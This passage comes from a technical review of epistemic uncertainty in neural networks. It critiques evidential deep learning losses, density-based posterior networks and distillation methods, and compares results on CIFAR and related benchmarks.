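$$\chi_{\text{post}}=\frac{n_{\text{prior}}\,\chi_{\text{prior}}+n\,\chi}{n_{\text{prior}}+n},\qquad n_{\text{post}}=n_{\text{prior}}+n$$

For ten classes, the prior has a pseudo-count of 10 and gives each class a probability of 0.1. If the linear layer gives a class 0.98 and n is 50, the final probability is (1 + 49)/60, or 0.83. If n is close to 0, the final probability is close to 0.1.

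For real values, χ contains the mean and the mean square. The prior has a mean of 0, a variance of 100 and a pseudo-count of 1. If the network predicts a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, then n = 99 gives a posterior mean of 4.95 and a variance of 2.2, while n = 0.01 gives a mean of 0.05 and a variance of 99. The same pseudo-count controls the certainty about both the mean and the variance, which amounts to the rule ν = 2α that *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* tests. The model therefore avoids evidential regression's problem of having four outputs to fit three quantities.

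For counts, such as the number of bicycles rented in an hour, the model predicts the rate of a Poisson distribution. The prior rate is 1, also with a pseudo-count of 1.

Charpentier and colleagues tested the model on bicycle rentals with three seasons left out of training. When rentals were treated as real values, the model detected winter data with an AUPR of 0.550, compared with 0.172 for evidential regression and 0.425 for an ensemble. The Poisson version reached 0.852, compared with 0.839 for an ensemble, but it was much worse calibrated, probably because a Poisson distribution does not suit these data. In depth estimation, the model detected street scenes with an AUPR of 0.932, compared with 0.627 for evidential regression, and the two methods had similar errors (29.7 and 28.9 centimetres, respectively).

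The new model had no such advantage on CIFAR-10. Its AUPR against SVHN was 0.778, compared with 0.792 for Posterior Network and 0.825 for an ensemble.

Charpentier and colleagues also prove that the pseudo-count falls to zero far from the training data. The growth that makes a ReLU network's softmax overconfident there also moves its features out of every region where the flow has appreciable density. The theorem assumes that the density is smooth enough and that the features do not become redundant. Like Hein and colleagues' result, it concerns the limit of infinite distance, so it does not rule out feature collapse among ordinary images.

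### Why flows need few features

Densities shrink rapidly as the number of dimensions grows. The table shows the pseudo-count at the centre of a class, where it is highest. The class has 5,000 examples, and its features follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Number of features | Density at the centre | Pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 796 |
| 6 | 0.0040 | 20 |
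| 10 | 0.00010 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.00000001 | 0.00005 |

With 20 features, even a typical example would count as unfamiliar unless training made the clusters much tighter. Natural Posterior Network compensates by replacing the training-set size with a constant that grows with the number of features. The total number of pseudo-counts is then a design choice and no longer equals the number of training examples.

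Postels and colleagues found that Posterior Network had to be limited to ten features or fewer, which they attribute to instability in training the flows together with the encoder. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 88.2%, the same as an ordinary network's. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 61.0% for the ordinary network, probably because ten features are too few to separate a hundred classes.

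DDU can work with hundreds of features because it needs only a ranking of densities, but it must estimate many covariances. The wide residual network has 640 features, and CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. The feature vectors of those images vary in at most 499 independent directions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 141 others. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so the density is undefined without a correction such as adding a little variance in every direction.

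On Dirty-MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues found that the average log density of test images rose from about −2.7 × 10¹⁴ with 1% of the training set to −1,279 with 10%. They interpret such increases as falling epistemic uncertainty, but the first value probably reflects a nearly singular covariance matrix, because 1% of the training set has only about 120 images per class for 512 features. On CIFAR-10, where the values are less extreme, the log density rose from −1,715 with 10% of the data to −325 with all of it, while an ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.46 to 0.05 nats.

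Shen and colleagues argue that density models may fail even in moderate dimension, but their demonstration uses a two-dimensional feature space. The flow correctly assigned high uncertainty to the empty regions of that space, but the encoder mapped OOD images onto the same region as in-distribution ones. This failure is therefore feature collapse, which even a perfect density estimator could not fix.

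Their larger tests raise doubts about the value of the flows. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Posterior Network's mutual information detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.944, while belief matching, which uses an equivalent loss without a density model, reached 0.975. Natural Posterior Network scored 0.178, so it usually ranked SVHN's street numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 test images. Its much better result in the original experiments suggests it is sensitive to details of training.

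### Familiar features and wrong predictions

Density measures how common an input's features are, not whether the prediction is correct. A digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 can lie in a dense region if the training set contains many like it, but the classifier will still be wrong half the time. A dog photographed in unusual light may have rare features and still be clearly a dog. Postels and colleagues make a similar argument. They found that on corrupted images, DDU's density separated right from wrong predictions less well than an ordinary network's softmax entropy.

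Whether an input counts as familiar also depends on the task. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects by shape. Its features may contain nothing about colour, so the network would probably not detect a change of colour. They consider this reasonable, since colour is irrelevant to the task.

### Fitting without OOD data

The main practical argument for density scores is that, unlike prior networks, they need no OOD images. DDU needs only the labelled training set and a single pass through it after training, so adding the Gaussians to an existing network takes little compute, and fitting them cannot reduce the classifier's accuracy. However, the ablations suggest that the scores will be less reliable if the network has no residual connections or spectral normalisation.

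Flows benefit less from this flexibility. In the motor experiment, Charpentier and colleagues obtained an AUPR of 0.718 when they added flows to an already trained encoder, compared with 0.887 for joint training. Without batch normalisation, accuracy fell to 15%.

Some density methods use OOD data in practice. Mukhoti and colleagues say that the strongest Mahalanobis results relied on held-out OOD images, although Lee and colleagues report that tuning on in-distribution data alone preserved the performance. The best version of Ray's detector, which also uses the Mahalanobis distance, beat an ensemble of five (average AUROC 0.883) and a score based on the nearest training examples (0.897). But its final stage had trained on images from SVHN, one of the three test sets, so some of its lead may come from having seen similar images.

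## What evidential losses actually teach a network

Prior networks, evidential networks and posterior networks all learn second-order distributions by minimising a loss over labelled examples, but the labels carry too little information to determine those distributions. Suppose one mint makes only fair coins, and another makes equal numbers of coins that always land heads and coins that always land tails. If someone tosses every coin once, both mints produce half heads and half tails, so the results cannot show which mint made the coins. Two tosses per coin would show this, because a coin from the second mint never gives two different results.

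Training data usually have one label per input, like the single tosses. As Bengs and colleagues explain, a classifier can still estimate class probabilities if it assumes that similar inputs have similar probabilities, because their labels then work like repeated tosses of one coin. Similar inputs don't provide a sample of the second-order distribution, however, because each input has only one true set of class probabilities. Any spread in the network's output must therefore come from something other than the labels, such as the form of the loss.

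### Full certainty without a penalty

Many second-order losses start with an ordinary loss L(π, y), such as cross-entropy or squared error, and average it over the predicted distribution Q. Both of these losses are convex in the probabilities, so Jensen's inequality applies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}\big[L(\pi,y)\big]\;\ge\;L\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}[\pi],\,y\big)$$

The average loss of many predictions is at least as large as the loss of the average prediction. Moving all of Q's weight onto its mean therefore never raises the loss, and usually lowers it. The table shows the average cross-entropy for a fair coin.

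| Predicted distribution | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet (1, 1) | 1.000 |
| Dirichlet (10, 10) | 0.719 |
| Dirichlet (100, 100) | 0.696 |
| All weight on (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 |

All four rows make the same prediction, and the loss falls only because the distribution narrows. Bengs and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that, at every sample size, a distribution concentrated at a single point minimises any such loss. After one toss that lands heads, the best Q puts all its mass on a heads probability of 1. After seven heads in ten tosses, it puts all its mass on 0.7. With the same ten tosses, Bayesian updating from a flat prior would give a Dirichlet (8, 4), with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.13.

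A Dirichlet can approach a single point but never reach it, so the loss has no minimum and the concentrations keep growing as training continues. Bengs and colleagues note that distributions over outcomes can concentrate on a single point in the same way. If a forecaster had to draw each forecast at random from such a distribution, and the score counted only correct forecasts, the best policy would be to put all the probability on the most likely outcome.

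### A fixed amount of doubt with a penalty

The usual remedy is a penalty that pulls Q towards a flat prior. Shen and colleagues worked out exactly what the network should then learn. For an input with true class probabilities η, the cross-entropy version of the loss, averaged over the labels, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}\Big[-\sum_c \eta_c\ln\pi_c\Big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha^{\text{prior}})\big)$$

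The logarithm of the prior's density is also a weighted sum of the $\ln\pi_c$, with weights $\alpha^{\text{prior}}_c-1$. Dividing the loss by λ and collecting these terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}\Big[\ln Q(\pi)-\sum_c\Big(\alpha^{\text{prior}}_c+\frac{\eta_c}{\lambda}-1\Big)\ln\pi_c\Big]+\text{const}=\mathrm{KL}\Big(Q\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}\big(\alpha^{\text{prior}}+\eta/\lambda\big)\Big)+\text{const}$$

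A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so the best output is $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha^{\text{prior}}+\eta/\lambda)$. It depends on the prior, the class probabilities and the penalty weight, but not on the number of training examples.

With three classes, a flat prior, λ = 0.01 and η = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), dividing η by λ gives (90, 5, 5), and adding the prior gives (91, 6, 6). The table compares this result with that of a Bayesian who starts from the same prior, sees labels in exactly the proportions η, and knows that they all share the same class probabilities.

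| Examples | Best evidential output | Mutual information | Bayesian posterior | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (91, 6, 6) | 0.0094 | (91, 6, 6) | 0.0094 |
| 10,000 | (91, 6, 6) | 0.0094 | (9,001, 501, 501) | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | (91, 6, 6) | 0.0094 | (900,001, 50,001, 50,001) | 0.000001 |

The two agree at 100 examples because a penalty weight of λ has the same effect as observing 1/λ labels. Bayesian inference counts the prior once, so the data eventually outweigh it. Bengs and colleagues point out that the evidential loss counts the prior again for every training example, so the balance between prior and data never changes.

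Setting λ to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, would reproduce the Bayesian answer for a single coin. Bengs and colleagues consider a weight that falls with N, but object that this would still set the learner's uncertainty from outside. With images, a further problem is that N counts the whole training set, and few of those images are relevant to any one input. With 50,000 images and λ = 1/50,000, the best output would treat every training input, however unusual, as if it had been labeled 50,000 times. Posterior Network's default weight of 0.00001 implies 100,000 labels per input, twice the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

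### Which losses the result covers

The closed formula holds for belief matching, posterior networks, and the in-distribution part of the reverse-KL prior-network loss. Malinin and Gales had already derived the same target for the last of these, with β in place of 1/λ. Shen and colleagues prove a more general version for other kinds of outcome, which covers the regression form of Natural Posterior Network. If squared error replaces cross-entropy, the target is still fixed but has no simple formula.

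Shen and colleagues group the original evidential loss with the squared-error version, but they analyse a penalty on all the concentrations. Sensoy and colleagues reset the correct class's concentration to 1 before computing the penalty, so their published loss never penalises evidence for the correct class, and the theorem does not cover it. The outputs that minimise this loss are quite different, as the table shows for two classes and λ = 1.

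| True class probabilities | Best concentrations, published loss | Vacuity | Vacuity by the closed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | first grows without limit, second is 1 | tends to 0 | 0.67 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (5.36, 1) | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (1.85, 1) | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1.12, 1.12) | 0.89 | 0.67 |

None of these values depends on the amount of data, so the main objection also applies to the published loss. A separate fault of this loss is that its vacuity measures label noise, which is aleatoric uncertainty, instead of the ignorance it is supposed to measure. This fits the link Davies and colleagues found between total concentration and misclassification.

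In the two middle rows, the second class gets no evidence, although it supplies 10% or 30% of the labels. Chen and colleagues observed something similar in trained networks, where the penalty reduced the total evidence for wrong classes to nearly zero. They argue that this cannot be right, because images of different classes inevitably share some visual patterns.

The theorem does not cover two other losses. It excludes the Fisher-information loss of Deng and colleagues because that loss's weighting depends on the network's own output. Shen and colleagues expect this loss to have an arbitrary target too, since it also uses a single set of network weights. Meinert and colleagues identified a separate fault in the evidential regression loss of Amini and colleagues, which has a minimum at which all the variance counts as epistemic.

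### Errors in the earlier proofs

In 2022, Bengs and colleagues published two theorems about penalised losses. If the penalty weight λ is too large, the best output does not converge to the true class probabilities, even with unlimited data (Theorem 2). If λ is positive but too small, the best output is still a single point at every sample size (Theorem 3).

Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the entropy of a single point to be 0. That value is correct for a distribution over discrete outcomes, but Q is a density over a continuous range of probabilities. A uniform density on an interval of width w has entropy ln w, which is −2.3 for a width of 0.1 and −6.9 for 0.001, and tends to minus infinity as the interval shrinks to a point.

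With this correction, the penalty on a single point is infinite for every positive λ, so a point is never the best output and Theorem 3 is false. The conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds, in a stronger form, because under the exact formula some uncertainty remains at every positive λ, however much data there is. Theorem 1 has no penalty term, so the mistake does not affect it.

The 2022 paper also reports a simulation that seems to support its theorems but needs careful interpretation. Bengs and colleagues generated up to 100,000 tosses of a coin and found the distribution with the lowest squared-error loss. They then divided the range of probabilities into 1,000 bins and measured the distribution's entropy, which would be 9.97 bits if it were flat. The table's second column gives their results for a fair coin with λ = 1. The other columns give the values that the loss implies if the penalty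 counts once for the whole dataset, or once for every toss as in their formula.

| Tosses | Reported entropy | Penalty counted once | Penalty counted for every toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.62 | 9.71 | 9.96 |
| 100 | 8.19 | 8.19 | 9.96 |
| 1,000 | 6.43 | 6.53 | 9.96 |
| 10,000 | 4.94 | 4.87 | 9.96 |
| 100,000 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 9.96 |

The reported entropies closely match the values expected if the penalty is counted once. They fall by about 1.66 bits for each tenfold increase in data, the rate at which an ordinary Bayesian posterior narrows. Bengs and colleagues interpret the remaining entropy at 100,000 tosses as a failure to converge, but the trend is close to what a good second-order learner should show. The simulation therefore does not demonstrate the fault in penalised losses. Without a penalty, the entropy is zero at every sample size, which supports Theorem 1.

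### Sample size and penalty weight in trained networks

The formula describes a perfect minimum, which trained networks may not reach. Shen and colleagues therefore trained several kinds of evidential network on image datasets of increasing size and measured the average mutual information on test images. Accuracy rose with more data, but the mutual information stayed almost constant. They found the same pattern on points drawn from three well-separated clusters in the plane.

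They also varied λ and found, as the formula predicts, that the aleatoric score changed even though the label noise stayed the same. The table continues the example with η = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), whose true entropy is 0.394 nats.

| λ | Best concentrations | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.9, 1.05, 1.05) | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | (10, 1.5, 1.5) | 0.63 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | (91, 6, 6) | 0.43 | 0.0094 |
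| 0.0001 | (9,001, 501, 501) | 0.395 | 0.0001 |

A small λ makes the aleatoric score nearly correct because the prior then hardly affects the prediction. It also makes the epistemic score tiny for every input that resembles the training data, even if the training set is small. No value of λ gives an epistemic score that responds to the amount of data.

### A reference distribution from retraining

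These arguments show that evidential outputs lack properties that epistemic uncertainty should have, but they do not provide a correct answer to compare the outputs with. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes one, called the reference distribution. It is the distribution of predictions for one input that we would get by drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary network on each.

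The predictions vary widely when the training sets are small and should agree more closely as the sets grow. Jürgens and colleagues treat the reference as what a second-order network should output if it has the same architecture and training procedure as the ordinary networks. They do not regard it as the true epistemic uncertainty, because it depends on the architecture, loss and optimiser. The reference at least responds to sample size, though a Bayesian could reasonably object that a learner with one dataset has no reason to care about datasets it never saw.

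They then compare it with what three types of loss produce.

Some methods average the class probabilities over the second-order distribution and then compute an ordinary loss. Theorem 3.2 shows that this loss cannot determine the spread of a Dirichlet. For example, the concentrations (9, 1) and (900, 100) both predict 0.9 for the first class, so they have the same loss. Evidential regression has the same problem, with ν and β in place of the total concentration. For counts, the loss can determine the spread, because a gamma distribution over the rate gives a negative binomial distribution for the counts, and each negative binomial corresponds to only one gamma. But the gamma then fits the scatter of the counts. If daily bicycle rentals vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, the fitted gamma will stay wide no matter how many days of data there are.

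Full certainty at every training input minimises the average loss over the predictions. Theorem 3.3 extends Theorem 1 of Bengs and colleagues from coin tosses to flexible networks, and from classification to regression and counts.

For either loss with a penalty on narrow distributions, Theorem 3.4 states that any data source has some penalty weight λ and some input for which the best output differs from the reference distribution. This is a weak result, because it does not rule out a good choice of λ. The proof is more informative, because it shows that the penalty is equivalent to fixing the total uncertainty over all training inputs, which Jürgens and colleagues call an uncertainty budget. λ sets the size of this budget, while the reference distribution depends on the data.

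For a single coin tossed N times, a weight of about 1/N would bring the evidential output close to the reference. With many different inputs, the reference is narrower where data are denser, so no single weight can make the output match it everywhere.

Jürgens and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation. Training inputs x came from the range 0 to 0.5, and each label was 1 with probability

$$0.5+0.4\sin(2\pi x)$$

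which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5. They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, and built the reference distribution by redrawing each set 100 times and retraining a small network. They then evaluated all the models on the range 0 to 1, half of which contained no training data.

Without a penalty, the network that minimised the average loss gave extremely narrow 95% intervals. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference intervals, especially where there were no data. The exact formula gives a total concentration of 102 in the training range at all three sample sizes. The interval should therefore stay at about 0.40 to 0.60 where the true probability is 0.5, but the reference interval should shrink roughly threefold between 100 and 1,000 examples.

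Jürgens and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance between each output and the reference. This is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was fairly large both inside and outside the training range, and varying the penalty weight between 0 and 0.5 made little difference.

In another test, they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 epochs. With the average loss and no penalty, the concentrations were still growing at the end, as Theorem 3.3 predicts. With the loss of the average prediction, the concentrations varied widely between runs, as expected if the data do not determine them. The penalty reduced both effects, so it stabilises training, but it does not make the uncertainty faithful.

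### Whether a better loss could exist

The results so far concern existing losses. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether any loss could do better. They start from proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster minimises in expectation by reporting their true belief. For example, someone who believes that the chance of rain is 70% minimises the expected cross-entropy by reporting 70%. Under a strictly proper rule, every other report has a higher expected loss.

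The second-order version asks for an honest report of a whole belief Q about the class probabilities. If a learner with belief Q reports $\hat Q$, and the loss compares this report with a single label, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[L(\hat Q,y)\big]=\sum_c \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}[\pi_c]\;L(\hat Q,c)$$

The right-hand side depends on the belief Q only through its mean. The Dirichlets (1, 1) and (100, 100) have the same mean, so every report has the same expected loss under both beliefs. A strictly proper loss would make the honest report the only best one under each belief. That is impossible here because the same reports are best under both, so no loss that compares a prediction with one label can be strictly proper.

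Bengs and colleagues also prove results about rules that are proper but not strictly proper, meaning that dishonest reports can tie with honest ones. One theorem rules out as proper every continuous loss that improves exactly when the average probability of the correct class rises. This seems too strong as stated. For two classes, the squared error of the average prediction meets the condition, and an honest report minimises it, although any other report with the same mean does equally well. Another part of the theorem rules out certain losses that favour flatter distributions, and they acknowledge that the two parts do not cover every loss. The simpler argument from the mean avoids these complications and is enough to show that the labels do not identify the spread.

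Shen and colleagues object that this work has limited applicability because it assumes a loss computed from labels, while most evidential methods minimise a KL divergence. The objection holds when the training target is a complete second-order distribution, such as the spread of many networks' predictions. Their proposed fix, Bootstrap Distillation, uses such targets. But the standard reverse-KL losses build each target from a single label and the chosen λ, so they also compare a prediction with one label, and the negative result applies to them.

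Critics of evidential losses largely agree that information about uncertainty must come from something other than a loss on individual labels. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning a second-order distribution requires a Bayesian approach with a prior, while Shen and colleagues conclude that it requires several plausible models.

### Evidential networks as OOD detectors

If the loss does not teach epistemic uncertainty, something else must explain the good OOD detection results. Shen and colleagues compare evidential learning with energy-based OOD detection, a 2020 method for ordinary classifiers. The energy of an input is the negative logarithm of the sum of its exponentiated logits. If the concentrations are the exponentiated logits, the energy equals $-\ln\alpha_0$, so low energy means a large total concentration.

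Energy-based training adds two terms to the cross-entropy. One penalises familiar inputs whose energy is above a chosen limit, and the other penalises OOD inputs whose energy is below another. Training a reverse-KL prior network has nearly the same aims. The target total concentration is about 1/λ for familiar inputs and K for OOD inputs, which corresponds to energies of about −9.2 and −2.3 when λ = 0.0001 and K = 10 classes. Whoever trains the network explicitly chooses the two limits in the energy method and, on this reading, also chooses the total concentration in the prior network.

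Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on CIFAR-10 with four values of λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, and averaged the AUROC over four OOD sets. Smaller values of λ generally gave better detection. Choosing λ for detection therefore favours very large total concentrations on familiar inputs, regardless of how much the network has learned about them.

In the second, they replaced the reverse-KL loss with a plain squared error between the logarithms of the concentrations and those of a fixed target:

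$$\big\|\ln\alpha(x)-\ln\big(\alpha^{\text{prior}}+e_y/\lambda\big)\big\|^2$$

Here $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This loss does not use the Dirichlet distribution, but the networks detected both OOD and ambiguous images about as well as before. Their performance apparently depended on the large target for familiar inputs, not on the statistical theory behind it.

The comparison is weaker for methods that train without OOD data, because they have no term that raises the energy of unfamiliar inputs. The formula for the best output applies only to inputs from the training distribution, and the loss allows any total concentration elsewhere. On the three clusters in the plane, belief matching, which uses neither OOD data nor a density model, did not distinguish regions with data from regions without. Yet it detected SVHN images very well when trained on CIFAR-10, so this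 success presumably depends on how image networks extrapolate. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that evidential OOD scores may act as density estimates in feature space, but they consider this an open question.

### How far a ranking is enough

Researchers can accept these criticisms and still use evidential methods. Jürgens and colleagues point out that OOD detection requires only relative uncertainty, which they think probably explains the strong results. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on search results, acknowledges that its loss has no faithful minimum and treats the output as a heuristic. It uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point.

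The defence is strongest for a single trained network that has to separate familiar inputs from very different ones, because researchers can check the ranking directly on labelled OOD test sets. Comparing vacuity between networks is less safe, because networks trained with different penalty weights produce values on different scales. Hofman and colleagues, for example, use different penalty weights for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

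Even the ranking of familiar inputs by uncertainty is doubtful. Suppose a classifier has seen ten examples of one kind of image and ten thousand of another, and both kinds have the same class probabilities. The closed formula gives them identical concentrations, so no score computed from those concentrations can rank the rarer kind as more uncertain. Active learning needs this ranking to find the inputs for which more labels would help. A real network may rank them correctly if training stops before reaching the minimum, but the loss does not ensure this.

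The ranking can also depend on which score the user computes from the same output. When Shen and colleagues tested Natural Posterior Network on detecting SVHN, its AUROC was only 0.178 with mutual information as the score but 0.670 with differential entropy.

A correct ranking is not enough when the size of the score matters. A laboratory that collects data until the epistemic uncertainty falls below a threshold might never stop, because the score may hardly change as data is added. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) cites the general conclusion that evidential learning is unsuitable for properly quantifying epistemic uncertainty. It also notes that few principled ways exist to test whether any method's second-order distributions have the right size, and proposes a notion of epistemic calibration for this purpose.

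## Training on a spread of models: distillation and Bayesian reformulations

The predictions of many networks can determine the spread of a second-order distribution, which single labels cannot do. Distillation, which trains one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of others, can therefore give an evidential network a target that depends on the training data.

### What a single set of weights leaves out

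Shen and colleagues trace the faults of evidential losses to a term that Malinin and Gales dropped from their formula for a prediction. That term is the distribution over the weights that remain plausible given the training data, and the data enter the formula only through it. When a single set of weights replaces this distribution, the formula no longer describes which other models the data would allow, and the regularisation weight λ sets the width of the Dirichlet instead.

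Their remedy is to generate many plausible networks during training and teach one student network how widely their predictions vary. Prediction still takes a single pass, but training takes a lot of computation. The method relies on the plausible networks agreeing more and more on familiar inputs as data accumulate while continuing to disagree on OOD inputs, which real ensembles do not always do.

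### Fitting a Dirichlet to many predictions

Suppose M networks each predict class probabilities for every training image. The distillation loss treats these predictions as M observations and makes them as likely as possible under the student's Dirichlet:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln \mathrm{Dir}\big(\pi^{(j)}(x_i)\mid\alpha_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi^{(j)}(x_i)$ is network j's prediction for image i. Minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the networks' spread to the student's output. The forward KL failed in prior networks because an ambiguous image had targets at several corners of the triangle. In distillation, the targets are the networks' predictions. If the networks capture the image's ambiguity, these predictions all lie near the middle of the triangle, and a narrow Dirichlet can fit them.

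Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows what the student should output for each image:

$$\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(\alpha_0)=\frac1M\sum_{j}\ln\pi^{(j)}_c$$

The table gives the solution for two classes when half the networks favour one class and half favour the other.

| Probability of the first class | Best concentrations | Mutual information, networks | Mutual information, student |
|---|---|---|---|
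| 0.55 or 0.45 | (50, 50) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | (3.1, 3.1) | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | (0.24, 0.24) | 0.64 | 0.43 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in every row, so the total concentration reflects only how much the networks' predictions differ. In the last row, the student underestimates this difference because a Dirichlet cannot put all its weight on two separate points.

### Where the models come from

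Ensemble distribution distillation, which Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales proposed in 2020, takes its predictions from a deep ensemble. Self-distribution distillation, which Fathullah and Gales proposed in 2022, needs only one network and varies its predictions with dropout. Shen and colleagues add Bootstrap Distillation, which trains each network on a different random 80% of the training set. They implemented all three with 100 predictions per training image.

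| Method | Source of the variation | Training runs, including the student |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distribution distillation | Random starting weights and training order | 101 |
| Self-distribution distillation | Dropout in one network | 2 |
| Bootstrap Distillation | Random subsets of the training data | 101 |

The student outputs an ordinary Dirichlet in each case, so the usual uncertainty scores still apply. To keep training stable, Shen and colleagues start with a temperature of 5, which flattens the probabilities, and gradually lower it to 1.

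Bootstrap Distillation is modelled on the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which comes from retraining on fresh datasets. But it uses random 80% subsets of one dataset, which overlap heavily and so vary less than fresh datasets would. For a simple average, 80% subsets give only half the correct standard deviation, while 50% subsets would give the correct one. Networks are more complicated than averages, but there is no reason to expect 80% subsets to produce exactly the right spread.

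Training the networks on subsets has an advantage over an ordinary ensemble. Each image is missing from the training subsets of about 20 of the 100 networks, so the student's target for that image includes predictions from networks that were not trained on its label. Every member of an ordinary ensemble is trained on every label, which may make the members agree more on the training images than on new ones.

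None of the three methods trains the student on OOD images. The student therefore extrapolates when it is given one, and feature collapse can still give that image features similar to those of the training images.

### Distilled networks against evidential losses

Shen and colleagues compared the distilled networks with six earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging over five runs. The OOD sets were SVHN, Fashion-MNIST, TinyImageNet and corrupted CIFAR images. The table's OOD column gives the average AUROC over these four sets, with mutual information as the score. The error columns give the AUROC for detecting wrong predictions, with the top class probability as the score.

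| Method | CIFAR-10, OOD | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-KL prior network | 0.760 | 0.866 | 57.9% | 0.818 |
| Belief matching | 0.943 | 0.900 | 54.3% | 0.826 |
| Posterior Network | 0.918 | 0.892 | 58.0% | 0.826 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 0.200 | 0.864 | 56.0% | 0.822 |
| Original evidential loss | 0.929 | 0.897 | 62.9% | 0.849 |
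| Fisher-information weights | 0.899 | 0.904 | 55.9% | 0.861 |
| Ensemble distribution distillation | 0.933 | 0.896 | 65.0% | 0.853 |
| Self-distribution distillation | 0.878 | 0.893 | 61.0% | 0.844 |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 0.949 | 0.902 | 65.4% | 0.857 |

Distillation has no clear advantage on CIFAR-10, although Shen and colleagues describe its advantage as clear. Bootstrap Distillation leads belief matching by less than 0.01, about as much as results vary between runs, and belief matching is slightly better on two of the four OOD sets.

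The case is stronger on CIFAR-100, where ensemble distribution distillation averaged 0.757 for OOD detection. The best earlier methods, belief matching and the prior network, both reached 0.706. With differential entropy as the score, ensemble distribution distillation averaged 0.809, and the best earlier method reached 0.704.

Distillation alone does not ensure good results. Self-distribution distillation averaged 0.588 on CIFAR-100 and scored 0.316 against corrupted images, much worse than guessing. Dropout varies the predictions of a single trained network, which may not be enough to represent the other networks that could fit the data.

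The Fisher-information method has the highest AUROC for detecting wrong predictions on both datasets. But AUROC only measures how well a network separates its own wrong predictions from its correct ones, and on CIFAR-100 the Fisher-information network makes many more wrong predictions than Bootstrap Distillation does. The benchmark also omits the teacher networks that supplied the training predictions, so it does not show how much information the students lost.

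### More data, and the price of training

Unlike evidential losses, Bootstrap Distillation passes the test of whether epistemic uncertainty vanishes as training data grows. When Shen and colleagues increased the amount of training data, its average mutual information on test images fell steadily towards zero. The fixed-target theorem does not apply because the student's target is the spread of the networks, which depends on the data. Shen and colleagues leave a proof for overparameterised networks to future work. Their experiment tests whether the uncertainty falls with more data, but not whether it is the right size at any given point.

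They also varied the number of networks from 5 to 100. More networks improved OOD detection, particularly on CIFAR-100, so training fewer to save compute makes detection worse.

Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how often the student will be used. Compared with an ensemble of five, a student trained on 100 networks needs 96 more training runs and saves four forward passes per prediction. Suppose each run lasts 100 epochs on 40,000 images, and training on one image takes as much compute as three forward passes. The student would then need to make roughly 300 million predictions to save as much compute as the extra training used. A fleet of vehicles would reach that number quickly, but a hospital classifying a few thousand scans a year never would.

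### A Bayesian derivation with the same kind of optimum

Other researchers keep the single set of weights and look for a better derivation of the loss. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, treat the network's output as a Bayesian update in which each label counts τ times. Their method, GEDL, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}[-\ln\pi_y]+\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(W/K,\dots,W/K)\big),\qquad \alpha_c=e_c+\frac WK$$

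Unlike the original evidential penalty, this one also covers evidence for the correct class. GEDL adjusts the prior strength W and the label weight τ during training:

$$W=\frac{K+0.5\,K\sum_c e_c}{1+K\sum_c e_c},\qquad \tau=\max\left(1,\ \frac{100}{\text{running sum of average }S}\right)$$

For ten classes, W is 10 when the total evidence is 0, 1.36 when it is 1, and 0.59 when it is 10, so the prior matters most when evidence is scarce.

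For any given W and τ, this is the cross-entropy loss of the fixed-target theorem with λ = 1/τ, and the schedule for τ does not change that. With ten classes, the total concentration S is at least about 2.3, so the running sum exceeds 100 after at most 43 terms and τ then stays at 1. A Bayesian learner's total evidence would grow with the number of relevant examples, but here the label weight falls during training and then stays at one label.

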